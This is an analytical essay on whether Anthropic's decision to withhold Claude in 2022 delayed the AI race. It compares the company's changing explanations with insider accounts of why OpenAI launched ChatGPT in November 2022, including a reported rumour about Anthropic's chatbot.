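# Did Holding Back Claude in 2022 Delay the AI Race? The Evidence from ChatGPT's Launch

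## What was held back, what was launched, and what is being judged

In 2022 Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company, had a working chat assistant named Claude but did not release it. On 30 November of that year OpenAI, a larger rival, launched a similar product, ChatGPT. Within ten weeks Google and Microsoft had announced their own chat products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said he feared setting off an AI race, in which companies speed up the development or release of AI because they fear a rival will do so first.

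The race began anyway, and it is still unclear whether Anthropic's decision delayed it, by how much, and what the answer implies for unilateral restraint, in which one company holds back without any promise from its rivals to do the same. Companies still face this choice. In late September 2026 OpenAI decided to hold back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In October the commentator Zvi read the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

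### The companies and their models in 2022

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. This first stage, called pretraining, costs the most. Developers then tune the model with human feedback, as the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes for GPT-4. A chat assistant is a model tuned to answer a user's messages in conversation. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the model so that further training could favour the better ones. A company with a strong pretrained model has therefore done most of the work of building a chat assistant. OpenAI had such a model by early 2022, when the model underneath ChatGPT finished training.

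Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021, according to a May 2024 TIME profile. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that the company raised $124 million in May 2021 and another $580 million in April 2022, when about 40 people worked there. It had no product open to the public.

OpenAI was better known. In 2020 it had released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). OpenAI trained ChatGPT on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also owned Bing, which competed with Google's search engine. Google had published the research behind the Transformer, the design that GPT models use, in 2017. It had also shown its own conversational model, LaMDA, about two years before it announced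 a public product.

### The order of events

- Spring 2022: Anthropic trains the first version of Claude, by its own account in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).
- Summer 2022: Amodei decides against a release, according to TIME.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview".
- December 2022: Google's leadership declares a "code red", a New York Times report that reached Hemmadi (2022), in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*, by 21 December.
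- 6 February 2023: Google announces Bard, at first for chosen testers only, in a post by its chief executive, Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*.
- 7 February 2023: Microsoft (2023) opens a limited preview of a new Bing with a chat function.
- 14 March 2023: Anthropic offers Claude to customers who request access, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023).
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, as covered that day by Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*.

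The first and last items on this list are less certain than they look. TIME reports that Anthropic finished Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT launched, while Anthropic's own post dates it to the spring. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use models internally before release, cites an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022". Nobody outside the company has published a test of that claim.

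Anthropic's release of Claude in March 2023 was only partial. It followed some months of closed trials with partners such as Notion and Quora, and Anthropic still chose who got access. The first version open to the general public was Claude 2, on 11 July 2023, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reported. Anthropic thus withheld Claude to some degree for over a year, keeping a working model from the public while using it internally or with chosen partners. Only the withholding before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 could have delayed a race that ChatGPT began.

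### Three claims in one story

The story as people usually tell it contains three claims:

1. Releasing a capable chat assistant would set off a race.
2. Withholding one would put the race off.
3. The time gained would go into safety.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes in general terms how a release can set off a race: when one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond quickly with their own releases, and they often cut planned safety evaluations short. Evidence that ChatGPT had this effect would include rivals moving up launch dates, reassigning staff or skipping reviews, ideally with documents from the time that name ChatGPT as the reason. Plans and budgets that predated ChatGPT and continued unchanged after its launch would be evidence against it.

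The order of releases tells us little about whether one prompted another. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3, and a few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Some commentators suspected that American companies hold trained models back until a competitor releases a strong one. The sequence is consistent with that, but, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out, no public evidence confirms it. Nobody trains a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) in a few days, so Kimi K3 can at most have changed Opus 5's release date. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, which left more time to react, but the order alone doesn't show that Bard was a reaction either.

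Even if ChatGPT set off a race, it doesn't follow that Claude would have. ChatGPT had more than a million users within six days (Carpenter, 2022, *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*). Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, might not have been able to serve that many. Moonshot AI, with four more years of industry experience to draw on, had to stop taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. A Claude launch in mid-2022 could have looked much like the one in March 2023, with a few business partners and a form for requesting access, in which case Anthropic held back a fairly small launch. However, engineers at OpenAI and Google would not have needed a million users to see what Claude could do, and a good demonstration might have been enough to alarm them.

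Withholding a model delays a race only if no other company is about to release something comparable anyway. Records that OpenAI and Google had no launch planned, or were waiting for somebody else to go first, would support the claim that Anthropic delayed the race. Records that an OpenAI launch was already on its way would not refute the claim, but they would limit the possible delay. The dates above give a rough upper limit, assuming that the first widely used chat assistant would have started the rush of launches whoever made it. The limit is the time between the day Anthropic could have launched and 30 November 2022, which is six to seven months counting from May, or about three by TIME's account, minus the time for any testing Anthropic would have wanted before a launch.

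Holding Claude back could also have sped up the race. If OpenAI heard about the unreleased model, it had a motive to launch early because it expected a rival to launch soon. Testimony from people at OpenAI would be more direct evidence of this than anything Anthropic can say about its own intentions.

Holding Claude back helped safety only if somebody used the extra months for something that would otherwise have come later or not at all. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had used Claude for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. Research findings, safeguards or rules that date from those months and depended on them would support the claim that the delay helped. Evidence that Anthropic's staff spent the time mainly on making models stronger, or that its rivals did so while Anthropic studied safety, would count against it. However, TIME credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators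 to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, so a later launch may also have meant later attention from governments.

### What "the race" can mean

*The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing* (Goldman, 2023) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "the race starts today" in search at the Bing event on 7 February 2023. He was talking about a product race, in which companies launch earlier than they otherwise would. When TIME writes that ChatGPT set off a frenzy of investment, it is describing an investment race, in which companies commit more money and buy more chips. Amodei said he feared a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. That is a capability race, in which the abilities of the best models improve faster, and it matters most for the dangers that Anthropic had in mind.

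A delay in one of these need not delay the others. Anthropic raised $704 million in its two early funding rounds, before ChatGPT launched and without a public product of its own, so at least some investors were willing to fund AI development before a chatbot had succeeded. Capabilities were also advancing before the public could see them. The Bing preview opened 69 days after ChatGPT's launch, and Microsoft said that it ran on a next-generation OpenAI model "more powerful than ChatGPT". OpenAI is very unlikely to have built such a model in ten weeks, so its researchers must have been working on it before ChatGPT launched. Fewer product launches that autumn would not by themselves have stopped that work.

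Fewer releases can even accompany a faster capability race. *AI Behind Closed Doors* considers a future in which companies stop releasing their best systems, share less about them and put all their effort into improving them internally. The race then seems to cool but continues. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal study of AI firms that try to keep to an agreed pace, assumes that rivals can observe a firm's new capabilities only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, so it can gain more by breaking the agreement. No such agreement existed in 2022, but most of the industry could not see what the unreleased Claude could do, and Anthropic could keep building on it.

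The three races affect one another. A successful launch brings revenue and attention, which attract investors, whose money buys the chips that train stronger models. A delayed launch can therefore delay the later steps too, though probably by less and only after some time. A three-month delay in the product race might have slowed the capability race by three months, a few weeks, or not at all. This effect has also become harder to measure since 2022. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and gave "the competitive landscape" as one reason.

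### Why one episode is hard to judge

Whether Anthropic delayed the race depends on what would have happened if it had released Claude in mid-2022 and everything else up to that point had been the same. Nobody can observe that world, and there is no otherwise identical AI industry to use as a control. An investigator has to reconstruct it, and the result depends on assumptions about whether Anthropic would have opened a free website or sold access to a few firms, and whether OpenAI would have launched earlier or decided that the market was taken. Whether ChatGPT started the race is a different question, which concerns a world in which OpenAI launched nothing. Writers often answer that question and treat the one about Claude as settled.

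Most of the testimony also came after the scale of the reaction to ChatGPT was known. Anthropic's post explaining the decision appeared on 8 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT. Amodei spoke to TIME in May 2024 and told the story again on a podcast that NDTV reported in February 2026. In November 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, introduced ChatGPT as "an early demo of what's possible", in a thread that Willison (2025) quotes. Since OpenAI itself presented ChatGPT so modestly, it is fair to doubt that anyone at Anthropic foresaw the scale of the response a few months earlier, though they may well have foreseen its direction.

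The witnesses also have interests of their own. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to the L.A. Times, and benefits from a reputation for restraint. TIME reported that many people in AI safety took the decision on Claude as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money and acclaim. TIME also disclosed that Salesforce, whose chief executive Marc Benioff owns the magazine, has invested in Anthropic. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and has reason to prefer a history in which it did not start a reckless race. Nadella was promoting a search engine. Google competed with Anthropic, but it was also Anthropic's cloud partner by February 2023 and joined a funding round that May.

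The testimony may still be true, but for these reasons records from before anyone knew the outcome deserve more weight than later recollections, and an admission against the speaker's interest deserves more than a flattering account of motive. Amodei told TIME that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut", and that concession is easier to trust than his account of his reasons.

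## Anthropic's accounts of why it held Claude back

Anthropic or its chief executive has publicly explained the 2022 decision at least three times: in the company's March 2023 post, in the May 2024 TIME profile and on Nikhil Kamath's podcast *WTF Is* in February 2026. The explanation has changed over time.

| Account | When Claude was ready | Reason for holding it back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
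| March 2023, Anthropic | Spring 2022 | The company gave priority to safety research | Claude's lead over public models shrank, so Anthropic began to deploy it |
| May 2024, TIME | Summer 2022 | Amodei feared a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems | OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and a race began anyway |
| February 2026, NDTV | Some time in 2022, before ChatGPT | Amodei feared an "arms race" that would leave too little time to build safely | Another company started the race, Anthropic released Claude, and the world "gained a few months" |

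### How the stated reason changed

In its March 2023 post, Anthropic wrote of Claude that it had decided to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It did not mention a race there, but in the same paragraph it explained that it mostly keeps capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up progress, and that it tries to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it publishes nothing. It gave its decision to hold Claude back as an example of this caution. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic warned that rapid progress may trigger competitive races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. Amodei's later version therefore has a basis in the 2023 post, though a reader has to connect the two passages to find it.

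By 2024, fear of a race had become the main reason given. TIME reports that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering one and opted to "continue internal safety testing" instead of releasing Claude. Testers look for faults in a model before people use it, which would mean that Claude was not yet fit for release. Safety researchers, by contrast, use a model to study methods that they hope will work on later ones. Anthropic had argued for that kind of research in 2023. It said that some methods, such as Constitutional AI (in which a model partly supervises its own training), only work on large models, and that much of the research requires building the models in-house.

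Anthropic also wrote in March 2023 that it did not believe the systems then available posed "an imminent concern". If it thought the same in the summer of 2022, it probably did not hold Claude back mainly out of fear that Claude itself might harm users. It may have been less sure then, before the public had used anything similar.

On the podcast, Amodei connected the two reasons by describing lost safety work as a consequence of a race. According to NDTV, he said that a release might "kick off an arms race" and leave Anthropic too little time to make its systems safe. This is the latest of the three versions and the most coherent, because safety research alone cannot explain why a company would withhold a model. Anthropic has studied Claude while selling it since March 2023. Research conflicts with a release only if the company lacks the people or chips to do both, or if the release would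 start a race that makes everybody hurry. The word "prioritize" in the 2023 post fits a shortage of people or chips at least as well as it fits a race.

The accounts also give different dates, spring and summer. Both can be right if the first version of Claude existed in the spring and Amodei only had to decide whether to release it some months later, after further tuning. In that case, the spring months were ordinary development, and Anthropic held Claude back for only about three months before ChatGPT appeared, when it might otherwise have launched it. Amodei's "a few months" fits that reading better than the six or seven months between May and ChatGPT's launch.

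### When a release became acceptable

In 2023, Anthropic said it could deploy Claude now that "the gap between it and the public state of the art is ...". Amodei gave a different condition in 2026, saying that once another company had set off the arms race, "now we can release our model".

These two rules can conflict. A company that follows the first should release a model once it would show the world little that is new, whether or not anyone is racing. A company that follows the second may release a model far ahead of anything public, as long as the race has already started and can no longer be prevented. ChatGPT's launch met both conditions, so Anthropic's behaviour that winter is consistent with either rule.

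Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in March 2024 is more informative. TIME describes the model as by some measures the most capable public system of the time, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Releasing it went against the 2023 rule but was consistent with the 2026 one. Either Anthropic dropped the 2023 rule within a year, or it had been following something closer to the 2026 rule all along.

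Amodei gave TIME a further argument for competing, which he calls a "race to the top." If Anthropic succeeds in the market, he argues, it can pressure rivals to copy its safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published policies similar to Anthropic's. But the argument is hard to reconcile with holding Claude back in 2022, because if Anthropic believed it then, it had a reason to launch first and set the standard. Amodei could answer, and may well believe, that a race to the top is worth trying only once an ordinary race is unavoidable, but that would mean Anthropic's case for restraint lasted only until another company launched.

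The accounts also differ on how far ahead Claude was. TIME writes that the model was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before, a strong claim given that he had been vice president for research at OpenAI. He was more modest on the podcast, where, in remarks quoted by NDTV, he said that Anthropic could see the power of these models and so could "a couple of other companies". That admission makes his fear of starting a race more reasonable, since a race needs rivals who can respond quickly. But it also makes withholding Claude less likely to have achieved much, because those rivals could have started the race themselves at any time.

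Amodei called the situation a "one-time overhang". An overhang is capability that has built up unreleased and may reach the world suddenly. NDTV takes him to mean that Anthropic briefly had an edge and chose not to use it. If the chance came only once, he was describing a past opportunity and made no promise to act the same way again.

### What investors heard

On the podcast, Amodei brought up the 2022 decision alongside other stands that had hurt Anthropic in some way, including its positions on chip policy, which had angered some of its chip suppliers, and its disagreements with the US administration over AI regulation. He also said that waiting had been "very commercially expensive". A sacrifice like this makes the company more appealing to policymakers and to safety researchers thinking of joining it, though it may worry shareholders.

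Eight months later, on 26 October, Anthropic filed its prospectus for shareholders, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The cover explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The cover does not mention its 2022 decision to hold Claude back. Zvi, who read the filing closely, concluded that Anthropic wants to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

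Both versions can be true, but the difference in emphasis shows that Anthropic adjusts how much it says about sacrifice depending on its audience. It gave its two fullest accounts of the Claude decision to audiences likely to admire that decision.

Anthropic had no public shareholders when it held Claude back in 2022. According to the prospectus, its founders will hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders who opposed another costly delay could not outvote them.

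### Evidence from before ChatGPT

All three accounts date from after ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic explained in March 2023 that its motto had been "show, don't tell", and that it was now publishing its views because more people had become aware of AI progress. A better reason, which it did not give, is that announcing a remarkable chat assistant while withholding it would have done much of the damage that a company afraid of setting off a race wanted to avoid. Anthropic's public silence in 2022 is therefore consistent with its stated motive, but a small research company with nothing to sell would probably have been silent too, so the silence is weak evidence for that motive.

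Anthropic's statements about itself in 2022 are more useful. When it announced its funding round in April, the same spring it trained Claude, it said the money would pay for infrastructure to study increasingly powerful models, as Financial Express recounts. A year earlier it had described its purpose as developing AI systems that people could better understand and control. Investors were therefore funding a research laboratory. Keeping a new model inside the company was normal for such a laboratory, and the company would have had to decide to depart from that practice to launch a public chatbot.

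Some of Anthropic's caution was also on record before Claude existed. In February 2022 its researchers published a paper on predictability and surprise in large generative models. Anthropic's 2023 post described this work as a study of how such models can lead to harmful behaviour, and of how people might misuse capabilities nobody had expected. Anthropic's concern about the consequences of deploying large models therefore predated ChatGPT, but this alone does not show why the company kept Claude private a few months later.

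The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that, after GPT-2, Amodei urged his colleagues there to scale up their language models as fast as possible but not to release them immediately. Anthropic chose the same combination in 2022. Amodei's stated motive is more credible because he argued for this approach years before he had a company of his own to promote. But the motive also looks less like simple restraint, because by Hao's account the aim of scaling so fast was to increase OpenAI's lead. At both companies, he seems to have sincerely wanted to avoid a product race while competing hard on capabilities.

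### Other explanations for the same decision

The most obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic was not ready. A public chat service needs servers, moderation, billing and support, and the company had never run one. If Anthropic had held Claude back only for fear of starting a race, it had no reason to keep waiting after early December 2022, when ChatGPT was already clearly popular. Yet it first offered Claude to customers 104 days after ChatGPT's launch. A company with a finished product would probably have moved faster.

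The size of any delay depends on when Amodei made his decision. TIME's account implies that he made it at the end of August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. If he had instead decided then to release Claude, and Anthropic had needed the same 104 days to reach its first customers, Claude would have arrived in the second week of December, after ChatGPT. In that case, withholding it would have delayed nothing. If he made the decision at the start of June, the same arithmetic gives a launch in mid-September and a possible delay of about eleven weeks.

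The calculation is rough. Anthropic might have released a bare research preview within a few weeks, much as OpenAI did. It may also have moved more slowly after ChatGPT because it could no longer be first. But counting the whole period from spring to November as time gained would require evidence that Claude could have been released immediately, and Anthropic has not published any.

Anthropic's funding may also have made the decision easier, because Amodei had plenty of cash and several investors who were unlikely to press him for a chatbot. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had led the April round, and TIME puts FTX's investment at $500 million. Earlier backers included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. TIME links all three men to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative methods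 and whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously.

This weakens the decision as a costly signal, an act that reveals someone's intentions because it requires a sacrifice. Anthropic did make a sacrifice in the end, but what a signal shows about resolve depends on how much its sender expected to lose. TIME writes that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune, but he can hardly have known in August 2022 how large that fortune would be.

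FTX, Anthropic's largest known backer, went bankrupt in November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT's launch, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic*, a magazine history of the company. The bankruptcy came too late to explain why Anthropic held Claude back that summer, but it could also have pushed the company to change course afterwards. Amodei attributes the change to the start of the arms race. But a company that needs a great deal of computing power has a strong reason to find paying customers when it loses its largest backer. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic gives this reason in any of the three accounts.

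A less flattering possibility is that Anthropic was protecting its lead. Holding back a strong model to avoid speeding up the field also keeps it from competitors, so outsiders can't tell the two motives apart from that decision alone. Anthropic's publishing record counts somewhat against a purely competitive motive. It publishes a good deal of safety research, and admits that methods for making models more helpful and honest, such as tuning with human feedback, are often "economically valuable". A company that cared only about its lead would have kept those methods private too. But a company whose main fear was helping its rivals advance might also have been more careful with them.

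Several of these motives were probably at work together. According to Singh, employees discussed whether to release Claude on the company's internal Slack in the summer of 2022. Some wanted to wait because they feared that other labs would rush out their own chatbots once the public had seen Claude. Singh adds the worry that nobody would then spend much time testing the second or third model. Amodei shared enough of this fear to hold Claude back. Singh wrote this four years later, in the month when Anthropic priced its shares for sale, so it is also a late account. But it describes a real argument among staff, which would be hard to explain if the company had simply been unable to launch.

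If those messages survive, they would settle more than any further interview. They would show whether anyone had drafted a launch plan with a date, whether the people who wanted to wait named OpenAI or Google, and whether engineers were saying that Claude was too slow or unreliable for the public. Hiring records and cloud contracts from that summer would show whether Anthropic was preparing to serve customers. The date of the first partner trial matters most. If Notion or Quora had access to Claude before 30 November 2022, Anthropic was already moving towards a commercial release before the race it feared began. If the trials began in December, that would fit Amodei's account well.

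Anthropic's fear of a race was probably genuine. It grew out of what Amodei had argued at OpenAI, and Anthropic wrote down a version of it before the story became valuable to the company. It is much less clear whether the fear was decisive. Anthropic had few staff and no product, and its funders were paying for research, so it might well have kept Claude internal that summer even without that fear.

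## Insiders' accounts of why OpenAI launched in November 2022

Withholding Claude could delay a race only until a rival had its own reason to launch. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman heard rumours in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. If this account is right, Claude helped to start a race even though Anthropic had kept it private for fear of starting one.

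People at OpenAI have given other reasons for the launch, including the failure of a different project and a wish for user feedback. Most of these are compatible with the rumour, which is the best explanation so far for why OpenAI launched when it did. But its sources are anonymous, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI had seen Claude.

### A chatbot on the shelf

*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), published in Fortune eight weeks after the launch, reports that a team at OpenAI began work on ChatGPT as a research project in early 2022. ChatGPT therefore took much longer than two weeks to build. GPT-3 often failed to produce what its users wanted, and the team hoped to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. A chatbot suited this method because the user's side of a conversation gives constant feedback on how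 well the system is doing.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, told Kahn that beta testers didn't take to the chatbot because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for professionals in particular fields, he said, but this also went badly, partly because it lacked the right training data. Releasing the general chatbot after all was almost a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt, and Brockman admitted he had doubted it would work.

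Brockman also spoke to Forbes that January for Konrad and Cai's article *The A.I. Era Begins Right Now* (2023). According to a Forbes passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to concentrate on specialised alternatives. It reversed course in November, after these had failed to catch on inside the company and while tools such as Stable Diffusion were setting off a boom in AI products. Nolan's *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'* recounts that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had taken off after its release in August.

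Stable Diffusion, a rival to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, had just won a large following. This may have made Altman quick to react to the next rumour. That is a guess, but the pressure from Stable Diffusion would have existed whatever Anthropic did with Claude.

The shelved chatbot is the best-documented part of the story, because a named executive described it on the record within two months of the launch. But Fortune and Forbes both relied heavily on that executive, so their articles are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Brockman's remark to Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" is believable, since executives rarely criticize a product that is making them famous. His failure to mention Anthropic as a reason for the launch is less informative. OpenAI was raising money in January 2023 and is unlikely to have wanted to tell reporters that it had launched out of fear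 of a much smaller company founded by its own former staff.

By November 2022, OpenAI had a trained model, a chat interface and some experience with testers. It still had to prepare the chatbot for the public, but it could do that quickly once someone decided to go ahead, so it didn't need a strong reason to launch.

### The rumour and the two-week deadline

Reuters attributes its account to four unnamed people "familiar with the matter". According to these people, in the text that Inside Retail reprinted, some OpenAI employees were working in 2022 on a "super-assistant" running on the company's advanced models of the time, while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. Officials at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Then the rumours about Anthropic arrived and Altman gave his order. One of the four recalled the mood as "we got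 to ship this in two weeks".

OpenAI had only about 300 employees at the time, by Kahn's count, so four people agreeing about an internal decision is a fair number. But Reuters doesn't say whether any of them heard the reason from Altman or from colleagues, and in a company that size one person's guess can soon be accepted as fact. They also spoke more than three years later, for an article about the feud between OpenAI and Anthropic, and that feud may have led them to overstate Anthropic's role in the launch.

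The story doesn't clearly flatter anyone. It makes OpenAI look hasty. It makes Anthropic look like a company that frightened its larger rival, but it also weakens Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months because Anthropic waited. The sources therefore had no obvious motive to invent it, though some may have had grievances that Reuters doesn't mention.

The reported plan to launch in March 2023 is less certain than the rumour. Officials "considered" it "at one point", which does not mean they set a date, and they may have dropped the idea before November. The plan is plausible because OpenAI did release GPT-4 in March 2023. But people describing it in 2026 know when GPT-4 came out, and they may remember a vague intention to launch an assistant with the next big model as a plan to launch one in March. If OpenAI still had the March plan in mid-November, the rumour brought its first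 chat assistant forward by about three and a half months. Otherwise, nobody outside the company knows when the assistant would have launched without the rumour.

Under the March plan, the public's first widely used chatbot would probably have arrived together with GPT-4, a stronger model than the one ChatGPT launched with. That later launch could have been a bigger shock, and rivals might have reacted even more sharply.

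A November 2025 Atlantic article, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, lends the rumour some support. The magazine wrote that some employees worried about rushing out an unfinished product, but that Altman pressed on, "hoping to beat a competitor to market" and to see how ordinary people might use the company's AI. The excerpt doesn't name the competitor. The article appeared a little over six months before Reuters published its account.

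Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel interviewed ten current and former OpenAI employees for their November 2023 article about the company in *The Atlantic*. *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023) reports this in a conversation with Hao from the same month. Hao was already working on the book that became *Empire of AI* (2025). The article and the book share a reporter and probably some interviewees, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

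Kenrick Cai co-wrote the Forbes article about the shelved chatbot, and Reuters credits him with additional reporting on its own story. Reuters therefore had a reporter who knew Brockman's version well, and it still presented the rumour as the trigger. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the reporters saw no contradiction between the two accounts.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the claim directly. Both companies declined to comment to Reuters on the broader rivalry between their chief executives, and Schulman didn't respond to a request for comment. Companies that are about to sell shares routinely decline to comment on feuds, so OpenAI's silence in 2026 is little evidence either way. OpenAI had addressed a different suspicion in January 2023. Kahn had raised the possibility that it timed ChatGPT to help its fundraising, and the company called the timing coincidental.

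### Altman's version

Altman agrees with Reuters that the decision was his. Keegan's *Altman* (2025) quotes him telling Josh Tyrangiel of Bloomberg that the rest of the company had asked, "Why are you making us launch this?" and had objected that the chatbot wasn't ready. He added that he seldom makes decisions by decree but had done so in this case. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Future Under Sam Altman — And Donald Trump* (2025), Tyrangiel attributes the choice to instinct, saying that Altman "read the zeitgeist" and thought the product was more than good enough. Tyrangiel doesn't mention a rival as the reason.

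Altman also wrote, in a passage that Fast Company Middle East quotes, that OpenAI had noticed developers enjoyed talking to its model in the "playground", a feature for trying the model out. He and his colleagues thought that a demo built around this experience would show people something important about the future and help OpenAI make its models "better and safer" through user feedback. Some evidence from before the launch also suggests that OpenAI wanted this feedback, since the project started as a way to collect it from conversations. OpenAI labelled ChatGPT a research preview from the first day.

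Altman therefore confirms the Reuters account that he gave the order and that his staff thought it premature, but he leaves out the part about Anthropic. If he was reading the zeitgeist of the AI industry, he presumably noticed what competitors were doing, so the two versions may describe the same decision with different emphasis. Altman has a reason to prefer his own version, in which he alone foresaw that ChatGPT would be a hit.

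Keegan reports that Altman told his staff they were failing to appreciate what they had. In Tyrangiel's account, Altman said something very similar about a week after the launch, when he had noticed that use of ChatGPT rose by day and fell by night, but that each peak and each trough was higher than the one before. He recognised the pattern from his years at Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises startups. So the remark shows that he understood early what was happening. It isn't evidence that he expected it, though it can seem to be when quoted beside the argument over whether to launch.

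### How little OpenAI expected

Hardly anyone at OpenAI seems to have expected ChatGPT to succeed. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. Some who did know about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users in five days. Altman, who had insisted on the launch, told an audience of investors in January 2023 that he had expected about "one order of magnitude less of everything", which roughly implies 100,000 users, no more than the highest staff guess.

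The people who built ChatGPT told MIT Technology Review much the same in March 2023, in interviews that Willison excerpts. Schulman had expected ChatGPT to be intuitive and to gain a following, but not to become nearly as popular as it did. Sandhini Agarwal, also on OpenAI's staff, said the response surprised all of them because people who work on such models every day forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. These interviews are good evidence about expectations, because several named people agree and none of them claims to have foreseen the response. The excerpts cover what happened after the launch, so they don't show what prompted it.

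The rumour could have prompted the launch even though OpenAI had low expectations for it. A company that hopes for 100,000 users has little to gain from beating a rival by a few weeks, but OpenAI also seemed to have little to lose. It had already paid to train the model, and calling the result a research preview limited the embarrassment if nobody used it. With so little at risk, a rumour would be enough to tip the decision, even if Altman thought the rumour had only a modest chance of being true. He would probably have demanded better information before rushing out a product on which he thought the company depended.

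Fundraising could have added to the pressure to launch. OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of about $545 million, according to documents that Kahn saw, and it was raising a large round of capital when it released ChatGPT. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment of as much as $10 billion. Fundraising alone is a weak explanation, because a chatbot that its own builders expected to flop was a poor way to impress investors. It is more plausible in combination with the rumour, since OpenAI's pitch depended on being ahead, and a good chatbot from Anthropic during negotiations would have made that harder to argue. No published source reports that Altman reasoned this way.

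### Which explanations can be true together

Nearly all of these accounts can be true at once. The shelved chatbot explains how OpenAI could launch within two weeks, and the wish for feedback explains why it chose a free preview with little publicity. Neither explains the date, because OpenAI could have collected feedback at any time after it had a working chatbot, and it had left the chatbot unreleased for months.

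The failure of the expert chatbots comes closer to explaining the date, since Forbes reports that OpenAI changed course in November. But a failed project doesn't usually create a two-week deadline for its replacement. Of these explanations, only the rumour accounts well for the hurry. Employees noticed the hurry, and Altman's own story of overruling them confirms it.

The accounts conflict on what would have happened without the rumour. If the failure of the expert chatbots had already persuaded OpenAI to return to the general one, it might have launched in December or January anyway, and the rumour brought the launch forward by a few weeks. If OpenAI was still leaning towards an assistant alongside GPT-4, the rumour brought the launch forward by several months. Knowing the order of events within November would settle this, but Forbes gives only the month and Reuters only "mid-November".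 OpenAI may therefore have changed its mind before anybody there had heard about Anthropic's chatbot, in which case the rumour only sped up the launch.

### Testimony under oath

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced a little sworn evidence about the launch. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued in 2024, accusing the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland in April 2026, and the witnesses included Musk, Brockman, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

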